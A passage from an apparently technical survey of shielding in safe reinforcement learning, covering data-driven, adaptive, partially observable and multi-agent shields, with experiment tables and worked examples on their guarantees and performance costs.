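With probability at least 1 − δ (90% in the experiments) over the record, every permitted action meets the threshold in the real environment. As with other threshold shields, small risks can still add up over a run. The proof assumes that each state has an action whose risk is below the threshold. If a state has none, the program permits the safest action and any others close to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

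Galesloot and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated tasks. For each task and size of record, they repeated the whole process 1,000 times and reported the average return over all runs and over the ten worst. The second average matters because a method can do well on average and still produce a disastrous policy from an unlucky record.

The shield generally helped most in the worst runs and with small datasets. In a *Pac-Man* maze with about 118,000 states, the ten worst runs with a shield did better on average than the typical run without one, regardless of dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small datasets never reached the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones fell in. With large datasets, both achieved similar returns.

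Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the returns, since only unsafe states carry a negative reward. A policy with a negative average return must sometimes have accidents, but one with a positive average may have them too, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the penalties for a few accidents.

In some tasks, the shielded baseline got worse as the record grew because the threshold was fixed. A small record gives wide intervals, so an action with a true risk of 5% may have a worst-case risk of 30%, and a shield with a threshold of 20% blocks it. A larger record might lower the worst case to 10%, and the shield then allows the action. An engineer who chose the threshold for a small record was relying on the wide intervals for extra caution, and should tighten the threshold as data accumulate.

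### Updating the shield during training

In the adaptive shielding method of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent collects data while it learns its task, without an existing record or a simulator that can start from any state. Accidents during data collection therefore count as safety failures. A program is given the possible transitions, counts how often each one occurs, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

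A robust shield blocks any action whose risk might exceed the limit, but the agent has to try the action to reduce that uncertainty. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, and if the agent never takes it, the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield assumes the risk is 10% and permits the action, which gathers data but may cause accidents.

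Brorholt and colleagues mostly use robust shields but let the agent bypass them in 5% of steps, when it draws a random action from all those available, permitted or not. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it also means that no guarantee covers training, since the agent can take actions the shield would block. The default method for calculating intervals also converges to the true probabilities but gives no confidence level for a finite amount of data.

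In three environments, the reward dropped after the shield's first update, at episode 1,000. Before that update, the shield had no data and every action looked unsafe, so it fell back on permitting those close to the safest. The first data changed the shield drastically, and the agent's policy no longer suited it. The reward recovered as the agent adapted, and later updates changed the shield less.

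More frequent updates weren't generally better. The table gives the final policy's reward and violation probability, averaged over 100 training runs. In "aircraft", a plane avoids another plane. In "antlion", an ant has to walk around a predator. "Sinkholes" has several goals among holes, and "gravity" has checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
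|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In the antlion environment, early updates probably confined the agent to the few paths it had already tried, but in the sinkholes environment they increased the reward. An engineer therefore has to find a suitable update interval by experiment, which is awkward when the experiments can cause accidents.

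Learning the model can reduce the agent's reward, as it did in the gravity environment. An agent without a shield received a reward of 30.35 but almost always crashed (99.2%). A shield with the true probabilities reduced violations to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but its agent's reward was only 8.27.

Robust shields can also discourage exploration, because the more often the agent visits a state, the narrower that state's intervals become and the safer it looks compared with unexplored states. In the aircraft environment, the agent found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route even though a safer one may have existed. The final policy's violation rate of 8.3% was above the shield's 5% threshold because the shield mostly had to use its fallback.

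Data also cannot make up for a badly chosen horizon. In a fifth environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the dangerous road, with a violation probability of 40.1%, while it took the safe road under shields that looked ahead 100 steps or more.

### Why building and certifying need separate data

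Counting transitions works only if the agent returns to the same states many times, which doesn't happen when the state is continuous. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has a list of known numbers, called features, and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features with unknown weights. Observing a transition from one state-action pair then also provides information about other pairs with similar features.

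Their shield uses a probabilistic controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, the agent can act so that it stays inside for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the winning region. To find a candidate, a program does the following:

1. It starts with all states that meet the safety requirement.
2. For each state and action, it estimates the probability of staying in the set by regression. It then subtracts a margin, which is larger where there are fewer data.
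3. It removes the states where even the best action falls below 1 − ε.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the set stops shrinking.

The confidence level of the margin applies to a set chosen before looking at the data, but the program uses the same data to search through many sets and to judge them, so it may keep a set that looks safe only by luck. Suppose 100 unsafe sets each have a 5% chance of passing a test on independent data. The chance that at least one passes is over 99%, and a search that reports only a set that passed would hide the failures.

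Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect two independent data sets. The program builds the candidate from one and tests this single, now fixed, candidate on the other. If the test has a confidence of 95%, the probability that it approves an unsafe candidate is at most 5%. (This isn't quite the same as saying that 95% of approved candidates are safe. If almost all candidates are bad, bad ones can still make up a large share of those approved.)

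The certification data have to come from fresh starts, with their own random numbers and a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the current shield or the learner. Splitting one record in half isn't enough if the agent's earlier experience influenced its later behaviour. Each new candidate needs new certification data, or a correction for repeated testing. The theory also requires separate data for each of the N steps, so long horizons need a lot of data.

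In a test on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the car had to stay within fixed limits on position and speed. Hashimoto and colleagues ran each agent 30 times for 4,000 steps:

| Agent | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| Deep Q-learning, shield | 30 | 28 |
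| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 | 20 |

SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, learns the value of the policy it is following. Shielded SARSA reached the goal slightly less often, probably because the shield restricts the fast movements needed to climb the hill.

All 30 runs were safe, which is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be up to about 9.5% per run. The experiment also sets the safety margin with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical confidence level, and its 108 standard features only approximate the car's motion, so it shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the theorem. The method also needs a small set of states and actions known to be safe before learning starts.

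### Learning the parameters of a proved rule

If engineers know the equations of motion but not all the numbers in them, they can prove once that a safety rule holds for every possible value and fill in the numbers later. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent, 2025) builds shields from such proofs. Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields need access to the equations themselves, not just a list of possible transitions.

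Under the proved rule for the continuously moving car, for example, a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second only if it has at least 11 + 72/b metres of free road, where b is its braking strength in m/s². If the engineer knows only that b is at least 3, the shield must require 35 metres. If braking tests on an empty road then show that b is at least 4.5, the same proof allows the shield to reduce the requirement to 27 metres.

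If the equations are right and b is at least 4.5 with 99% confidence, then the rule is safe with 99% confidence. The car can learn b far from any obstacle because the same b applies everywhere. But if the brakes wear out after the tests, b must be measured again before the shield can be trusted.

### Shields that are themselves learned

When the equations, the possible transitions and useful features are all unknown, the remaining option is to learn directly which actions the shield should block. ADVICE (Bethell and colleagues, 2025) uses an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns compressed descriptions of its inputs, as its shield. According to Brorholt and colleagues, a later phase of reinforcement learning adjusts the safety threshold. Latent shielding instead simulates possible futures inside a compressed model learned by a neural network. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that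 existing shields based on learned dynamics generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, try to narrow this gap with a method that can use different amounts of prior knowledge. It trains a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a backup policy, which only tries to avoid accidents. The shield lets an action of the task policy through if the backup policy could take over afterwards at a low enough risk. There are three versions:

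- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- With probabilities estimated from data, the shield checks a limited number of steps ahead, and the guarantee is statistical.
- Without any model, the agent learns a safety critic, a function that estimates the risk of each action directly. The guarantee here is one of convergence, so it says little about the early part of training.

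Unlike a verified backup policy such as full braking, which is safe before learning begins, this backup policy has to be learned. It is trained with an undiscounted penalty of 1 for reaching an unsafe state. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, an accident 100 steps away would count only about a third as much as an immediate one, so the policy might learn to postpone accidents instead of preventing them.

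To keep small risks from adding up to more than the overall limit, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step t its own threshold εₜ, and the thresholds may sum to at most that limit. After the task policy's last action before an accident, only the backup policy acts, so accidents for which this last action came at step t have a probability below εₜ. The total probability of these accidents over all steps is therefore at most the sum of the thresholds. The backup policy can also fail before the task policy has acted at all, so the designer must count that risk toward the overall limit too.

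Equal per-step thresholds are simple but strict. With a limit of 0.01 over 100 steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.0001, so the car may never accelerate when it has four free cells, because doing so carries a risk of 0.01. A risk-budget shield would allow it once.

The proof assumes that the shield estimates the backup policy's risk correctly, but a critic that is still being trained may not do so. In small, finite environments, RECREG behaved as the theory predicts, while comparable methods couldn't reliably maximise reward while staying within the safety limit. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for larger problems on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains agents inside a learned neural model of the environment. It reduced violations while earning good returns compared with similar methods. Its safety guarantee requires the neural model's predictions to be well calibrated, which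 the lower violation counts support but don't prove.

### How much unsafe data comes first?

How much of the guarantee remains depends largely on how a method handles untried actions. A robust shield blocks them until there is evidence that they are safe, whereas a safety critic whose risk estimates start at zero allows them and learns to forbid them only after accidents.

An engineer can gather evidence that an action is safe without causing any accidents. If the action has succeeded 299 times in a row, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 successes. Testing a dangerous action is more likely to cause accidents. At speed 2 with one free cell, where any slip causes a crash, collecting 100 observations at a slip probability of 0.1 causes about ten crashes. If the engineer knows that the slip probability is the same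 everywhere, the car can collect all 100 observations on an open road without crashing.

| Method | Known in advance | Source of data | Accidents before the shield is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Possible transitions, or their smallest probability | Simulator that can start in any state | Only simulated ones |
| Robust offline shielding | Possible transitions | Existing record | Those already in the record |
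| Adaptive probabilistic shielding | Possible transitions | The agent's own training | Likely, especially before the first update |
| Invariant sets for linear MDPs | Features and a small safe set | Shielded training and separate test runs | Few, if the safe set is right |
| Parametric proofs | Equations and cautious limits on the parameters | Measurements during use | None, if the limits are right |
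| RECREG without a model | Which states are unsafe | The agent's own training | Enough to train the critic |

Collecting data in a simulator avoids real accidents, but the resulting confidence intervals describe the simulator. If the simulated car slips in 10% of moves and the real one in 30%, a million samples give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The same problem arises when a shield built from summer data is used in winter. Confidence intervals account for the limited number of observations, but not for a difference between the environment observed and the one where the shield is used.

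## Do shields work when the state is only partly seen, or when several agents act at once?

A shield can still guarantee safety when the agent sees only part of the state, if it tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. With several agents, a single joint shield works only for very small groups. Larger groups need separate shields, which rule out some safe combinations of actions. In these settings, the safety model must also describe what the sensors can report and what the other agents may do.

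### One action for every possible state

A drone in fog receives an observation that several states could have produced, not the state itself. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds a set of observations to an MDP and gives the probability of each observation in each state.

Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which can't hover, reaches a fork in a canyon. A cable blocks one of the two branches.

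| State | Fly left | Fly right |
|---|---|---|
| L: the cable is on the left | Crash | Safe |
| R: the cable is on the right | Safe | Crash |

Each state has a safe action, so a shield that can locate the cable can always permit one. In fog, L and R look the same, and either action causes a crash in one of them, so the shield can't guarantee safety once the drone is at the fork.

The shield has to intervene before the drone enters the canyon. Entering wouldn't cause an immediate crash, and wherever the cable is, the drone would still have a safe action once inside. A shield that checked the possible states one at a time would therefore let it enter. The correct shield checks the whole set {L, R}, finds no action that is safe in both states, and blocks the entry. If the drone could locate the cable by radar on the approach to the fork, the set would shrink to {L} or {R}, and the shield could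 let the drone in.

### Shields that track sets of states

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build such shields for deep reinforcement learning. Their shield keeps a belief support, which is the set of all states with a nonzero probability given the actions and observations so far. After each action, it updates the set in two steps:

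1. It collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in the current set.
2. It removes the states that couldn't have produced the new observation.

The shield permits an action if every belief support that could follow is "winning", meaning that some policy can keep the agent safe from there. This is the same safety game, played on sets of states instead of single states.

Neither the update nor the test for winning uses probabilities. Carr and colleagues rely on the result that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing, however likely each state is. The engineer therefore needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible. A conservative model is enough for a shield that only avoids bad states, as in the ordinary safety game. A shield that also keeps a goal within reach needs the exact set of possible transitions, because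 with a conservative model the only route to the goal could go through a transition that doesn't exist.

The drawback is that a model with 37 states has over 137 billion nonempty sets of states, although most never occur. Carr and colleagues compute their shields with a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) that uses satisfiability solving, a search for values that make a logical formula true. In the worst case, its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Finding the policy with the highest reward is even harder, since no algorithm can do that for every POMDP, even with a complete model.

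They tested the shields on six tasks in grid worlds:

| Task | What the agent has to do | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps without knowing its exact position | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid with noisy position and battery readings | 270 | 6 s |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach an exit before a faster robot catches it | 4,232 | 142 s |
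| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner without meeting patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 s |

In Evade, the agent sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded run, the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned, which reduced the set of possible states.

### What the shield does to learning

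A shield helps most where an unshielded agent rarely survives long enough to earn a reward. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With the shield, it can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it receives useful rewards from the start of training. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in its corner and averaged a reward of −100, when 991 was possible.

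The shield made little difference in Evade, where it rarely had to block anything. A random agent reached the exit in only about 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with 1% without it. In Refuel, the shield could be a disadvantage when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent had to go back to recharge.

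Part of the benefit might come from the belief support itself, which summarises the agent's history. Carr and colleagues therefore gave this summary to unshielded agents as an extra input. This sped up learning in some tasks, but less than the shield did, and the agents still violated the safety requirement. The belief support describes where the agent may be, but the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous there.

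The same study compared two ways of removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either switching it off at once or applying it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. The table shows the average number of violations per task for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which was trained for 5,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
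| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The second column makes gradual removal look somewhat better than it is, because the shield was still blocking some actions during training. The last column is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a 100-fold difference. An agent can evidently learn most of what its shield enforces if the shield is removed slowly enough. Five violations are too many for a system that needs an absolute guarantee, but they may be acceptable where a violation is only a nuisance.

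### When the shield's input is late or wrong

The theorems of Carr and colleagues hold even if the transition probabilities are wrong, provided the model describes the observations correctly. If a sensor can report something that the model rules out, the shield may remove the true state from its set of possible states, and the guarantee no longer holds. Modelling the sensor error fixes this, because each reading then stands for all the states that could have produced it.

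Suppose the distance sensor of the car on the short road can be wrong by one cell in either direction. If it reads five free cells, there may be four, five or six. At speed 1, the shield would permit accelerating with five or six free cells but not with four, so it has to block acceleration even when the true distance would allow it. The car's safe fallback is always to slow down as much as the rules allow, so the shield can assume the smallest possible distance.

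A delay works in the same way. If the reading is one step old and the car has moved at speed 1 since then, it has covered one or two more cells. The shield subtracts two cells for each step of delay. For a car that has been travelling at speed 1, these are the smallest readings at which the shield can permit speed 2:

| Sensor | Smallest reading |
|---|---|
| Exact and current | 5 |
| Wrong by up to one cell | 6 |
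| Exact but one step old | 7 |
| Exact but three steps old | 11 |
| Wrong by up to one cell and three steps old | 12 |

The car stays safe for any error and any delay, as long as the shield uses the right limits, but it becomes less useful as the error or delay grows. With an error of up to 19 cells, a reading of 20 might mean that only one cell is free, so a parked car has to stay parked.

Other systems have a sharp limit on sensor error. Suppose the two possible positions of the canyon cable are 20 metres apart, and the drone's radar measures the cable's position with an error of up to e metres. If e is below 10, every reading fits only one position, and the drone can pass safely. If e is 10 or more, a reading halfway between the positions fits both, and no shield can guarantee a safe passage. To find the limit for a more complicated system, an engineer can increase e and recompute the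 shield until none exists from the starting state.

The same guarantee holds if an attacker alters the readings by at most e, because the safety game already assumes the worst possible reading.

For probabilistic shields, it matters whether sensor errors are random or caused by an attacker. Könighofer and colleagues suggest assuming that sensors fail with some probability and keeping the resulting risk low. If two independent sensors each give a wrong reading 1% of the time, both are wrong in only 0.01% of cases. But an attacker who controls the connection to both sensors can alter both readings whenever this does the most damage, so the 0.01% figure no longer limits the risk.

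A shield can detect some attacks by comparing the readings with its model. If the car had ten free cells and then moved at speed 1, it must now have eight or nine. A reading of 15 would leave no possible states, so either the sensor or the model must be wrong. A more careful attacker could hide each slip by reporting a distance that fits a move of one cell when the car moved two. If the car slipped on each of five moves, the reported distance would end up five cells too high, even though each reading was consistent with the one before.

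If the attacker can change the readings without limit, they carry no information, but the shield can sometimes still let the car move. A car that starts with exactly 20 free cells can safely make ten moves at speed 1 without its sensor, because even if it slips every time, it uses only 20 cells. These moves bring it at least ten cells closer to the obstacle. The guarantee depends on the starting distance and the rule about slipping, which the attacker can't change by altering the readings.

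### Why one shield for all agents doesn't scale

In the earlier examples, other agents were part of the environment, and the shield had to ensure safety whatever they did. This requirement is needlessly strict if all the agents belong to the same team, since their shields can be designed together.

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each can wait or cross. They collide only if both cross. A joint shield treats the robots as a single agent with four joint actions and blocks only the one in which both cross.

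A joint shield grows quickly with the number of agents, because their states and actions multiply. If a drone can be in any of 36 cells and has five actions, a shield for one drone has to consider 180 combinations of state and action. Two drones give 32,400 combinations, and four give about a billion. The joint shield also has to receive the observations and proposed actions of all agents before any of them moves, so a lost message can stop the whole team or make it unsafe.

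In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built joint shields for two agents on four grid maps. When a joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, so if both agents try to cross a bridge, only one has to wait. The agents had no collisions, but the researchers couldn't compute a joint shield for more than two agents on these maps.

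### Dividing the space

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also propose factored shielding, which divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. A shield is responsible for whichever agents are in its block. Each time step has three phases:

1. The algorithm finds the block that each agent is in. If an agent's action would take it into another block, the algorithm turns the action into a request to leave one shield and join the other.
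2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its block and replaces unsafe ones.
3. An agent may change blocks only if both shields agree. Otherwise, it takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

Factored shields work for more agents because each shield has to consider only a few at a time. In two navigation tasks with four agents, unshielded agents collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, while agents with factored shields never collided. In the second task, where they collided far more often, the unshielded agents earned a higher reward than the shielded ones.

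The weak points are the borders between shields. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can get stuck there because the shields don't share enough information and reject safe moves. The shields on either side of a border also still have to communicate. In addition, the default action has to be safe everywhere, and not every system has such an action.

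### Splitting a joint shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits an existing joint shield into one shield per agent, so the agents don't need to communicate. Each agent gets a list of permitted actions, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe.

Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action, then tries adding actions to each agent's list one at a time. On the bridge, it might start with both robots waiting. It adds "cross" to robot 1's list, which is safe because robot 2 can only wait. Adding "cross" to robot 2's list as well would let both robots cross at once, so the algorithm leaves that action out. Robot 1 may then wait or cross, while robot 2 has to wait. An added action must also leave each agent able to work out the shield's next state from what it observes, since otherwise the agent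 wouldn't know which list applies.

The result is safe, but it permits only two of the three safe combinations. If robot 2 has the more urgent delivery, the opposite lists would have been better for the team. Even so, Melcer and colleagues found that agents with these shields performed about as well as agents with a joint shield in several tasks. The method doesn't solve the problem of size, because it requires computing the joint shield first.

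### Letting each shield rely on the others

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a small shield for each agent rather than a joint shield. They compute each one in a model that contains only what that agent observes.

Their main example is a line of cars. An unpredictable driver controls the front car, and an agent controls each of the others. Every second, each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². All distances must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

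A shield that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front can be computed only for the car at the back. Any other car might be hit from behind, which would bring both cars to a standstill, and a damaged car can't keep its distance. Since the safety game assumes the worst about the car behind, there is no safe strategy for the car in front of it.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each shield may rely on what certain other shields enforce. It works as follows:

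1. The engineer writes a local requirement for each agent, such as "never hit the car in front", so that the local requirements together imply the global one.
2. The engineer puts the agents in order. Here, the order runs from the back of the line to the front.
3. A program computes the first agent's shield without any assumptions about the other agents.
4. For each later agent, the program removes everything from the model that the requirements of earlier agents rule out. It then computes a shield for what remains.
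5. If the shields leave at least one joint action in every state, the agents can use them without communicating.

The second car's shield can assume that the car behind never hits it, because the first car's shield enforces this. As in the fog example, an observation counts as safe only if every global state that fits it is safe.

The order prevents circular arguments. Without it, robots 1 and 2 could both cross the bridge because each shield assumes the other robot will wait. Each shield would be correct under its assumption, but the robots would still collide.

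Separate shields took much less time to compute than a joint one. With three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues had computed less than 3% of a joint shield after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took three seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents in a line of ten cars could use it because they face the same problem. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten storage units, the shields took less than a second.

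The order also helps with training. Once the shields rule out collisions from behind, a car's situation depends only on the cars ahead of it, so the agents can learn one after another, starting near the front. In the line of ten cars, training this way reduced the sum of the distances between cars (lower is better) to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random actions. The best unshielded policy, trained with a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation, reached 16,854, but its cars followed each other so closely that they risked a crash.

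Engineers must still find suitable local requirements by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The guarantee also fails if one of the agents has no shield. If a human drives the last car and hits the one ahead, the shield of the car that was hit relies on a false assumption, and the assumptions that build on it are false too.

### Guarantees in a circle

Some teams have no natural order, because each agent depends on the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) handles these teams with a contract that gives each agent an obligation, such as "robot 2 waits until robot 1 has crossed". A program accepts the contract only if the obligations together imply the global requirement, and if the agents can have separate lists of permitted actions that keep all the obligations at every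 future step. The shields can then rely on each other circularly, because the program has checked all the obligations together.

On the bridge, one contract lets robot 1 go first and another lets robot 2 go first. During training, a selection rule tries the accepted contracts and increasingly uses those that earn the highest reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so a partly completed switch can't affect safety.

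Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. Without a contract, nothing guarantees that the others will stay on the plates, so the runner's shield keeps it out of the doorways. In three of the six tasks, including this one, no set of independent shields could enforce the full requirement. Where independent shields did exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with independent shields, and almost as much as agents with a joint shield. Contracts remove the need for agents to communicate, but the program still has to check each contract against the joint states of all agents, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

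### Several agents that each see something different

In the hardest case, several agents act at once, each sees a different part of the state, and none can communicate. According to *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information.

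*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent a shield with a memory. The engineer describes safe behaviour for the whole team in a small programming language, and a compiler turns this description into a joint shield and then into local ones. Each local shield tracks all the states the joint shield might be in, given what its own agent has seen, and permits only actions acceptable in all of them.

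Memory helps even when agents see nothing. In one example, two robots receive the same observation at every step, so a shield that used only the current observation could not determine when a move was safe. The new shields instead follow a fixed sequence of three safe steps, and a verification program confirmed that the robots never collide. This works only if both robots start in the positions specified in the model.

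Yang and Yoshida also tested small grids with robots that chose at random among the permitted moves. The strict shield in the table applies one rule to every situation, while the flexible shield's rule depends on what the robot observes. The view is the number of cells a robot can see in each direction. Each grid shown has 16 cells, nine of which are obstacles.

| Robots and view | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All robots reach their targets |
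|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 robots, 2 cells | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 robots, 2 cells | Flexible | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 robots, no view | Flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 robots | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 robots, 1 cell | Strict | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 robots, 1 cell | Flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 robots, 2 cells | Flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

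No shielded run ended in a collision, but the flexible shield sometimes failed, meaning that it couldn't find any action that was certain to be safe, as with the drone at the fork. A real robot would still have to do something at that moment, without the shield's guarantee of safety. The strict shield never fails, but it mostly keeps the robots where they are, and a wider view hardly changes its results. A wider view helps the flexible shield a lot. With three robots, extending the view from one cell to two reduced its failures from 41.4% to 2.2% and doubled the share of runs in which every robot reached its target.

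## What does shielding cost in task performance?

A shield often raises the return an agent reaches in a limited amount of training, although in principle it can only lower the best return the agent could reach. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated tasks with an accurate safety model, so it gives little indication of how much a coarse or wrong model would reduce performance.

### Four different costs

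The cost of a shield can mean four things:

- the loss in the best attainable return, which is what an ideal learner would get behind the shield after unlimited training
- the change in the speed of learning, measured by the steps or episodes the agent needs to reach a given return
- the rate of intervention, which is the share of the agent's choices that the shield blocks or replaces
- the computing time that the shield adds to each step

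A shield's intervention rate is easy to misread because it depends as much on the agent as on the shield. On the larger drone grid of Heck and colleagues, the absolute shield permitted only 16% of the greedy agent's choices but 98.7% of the timid agent's. The rate also doesn't measure lost reward. A drone may lose almost no reward when a shield changes its path a hundred times over an open field, while a single intervention that blocks the only bridge can make the task impossible. Heck and colleagues report how often their shields intervened and how safe the agents were, but not how much reward the agents lost.

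A shield's computing time matters little if the agent acts slowly. The slowest online shield in the same study took about 1.4 milliseconds per query, while a drone that makes ten decisions per second has 100 milliseconds for each.

When an agent trains in a fast simulator, the shield may take longer to run than the simulation. A shield that doubles the time per step saves training time only if the agent needs fewer than half as many steps. In the Particle World task of Corsi and colleagues, a shield that ran at every step made episodes take more than 30 times as long. To avoid lengthening training, it would have to reduce the number of episodes by the same factor.

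### Why a shield cannot raise the best attainable return

The agent and its shield together produce one action at every step, so the combination is itself a policy for the original environment. Its return can't exceed that of the best policy for that environment.

This argument assumes that the agent could have learned to do whatever the shield does, which isn't always true. In Alshiekh and colleagues' *Seaquest* experiment, the agent observed only the screen, while the shield received the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield with better information than the agent can raise the best return the agent can achieve.

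Apart from such cases, the loss in the best attainable return has two parts. Writing J for the expected return:

```
J(best policy) − J(best shielded policy)

  =  J(best policy) − J(best safe policy)             price of the requirement
  +  J(best safe policy) − J(best shielded policy)    price of the shield
```

Enforcing a safety requirement lowers performance when the best unrestricted policy is unsafe, and every method that enforces the requirement incurs this loss. The shield can add a further loss relative to the best safe policy, which a better shield could avoid. An absolute shield with an exact model adds no further loss because it permits every safe policy. If a shield is too lenient, the agent can outperform the best safe policy by violating the requirement. For instance, a threshold shield limits the risk of each action but may let the total risk of a run exceed the limit.

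The car on the short road illustrates both losses in performance. Suppose it starts at speed 1 with four free cells ahead and, to unload, must stop with at most one free cell ahead. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a crash carries a penalty of 10 and ends the trip, and the car slips with probability 0.1.

The best policy overall accelerates, slows down and stops. It takes 2.99 steps on average and crashes with probability 0.01, so its return is −2.99 − 0.01 × 10 = −3.09. The best policy that never crashes approaches at speed 1 and takes 3.81 steps on average, which gives a return of −3.81. Requiring that the agent never crash therefore lowers the best possible return by 0.72. The absolute shield permits the slower policy, so it lowers the best possible return no further.

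How much the requirement lowers the return also depends on the reward. If the penalty for a crash were 100 instead of 10, the faster policy would have a return of −3.99, and the safe policy would be the best overall. The requirement doesn't lower the best achievable return once the penalty for a crash exceeds the penalty for 82 steps.

### What a coarse model can cost

Now suppose the engineer builds the shield for a car that can slip by up to two extra cells, although the real car slips by at most one. At speed 1, such a car could move three cells, so the shield permits speed 1 only when at least three cells ahead are free.

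The car can no longer drive from two free cells to one. It reaches the unloading point only if it first moves one cell without slipping and then slips on the next move, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of trips. In the other 91%, it stops permanently with two free cells ahead. The shield causes this entire loss, since the real car could always have arrived safely, and no amount of training can recover it.

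The coarse model reduces performance this much because the goal is right next to the hazard. On a long open road, an extra cell of distance would hardly matter.

### Why the return often rises anyway

After limited training, an agent usually falls short of the best policy available to it. A shield raises the return if it reduces this shortfall by more than the two losses combined.

A shield can help an agent learn by keeping it alive long enough to earn a reward, as in the Obstacle task of Carr and colleagues. Suppose an untrained agent needs 20 steps to reach its goal and has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It survives all 20 steps in about 12% of attempts. If a shield prevents these mistakes without making the route longer, the agent reaches the goal about eight times as often, and so has far more successes to learn from. According to Könighofer and colleagues, shields are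 especially helpful when rewards are sparse. A shield also leaves the agent with fewer actions to try.

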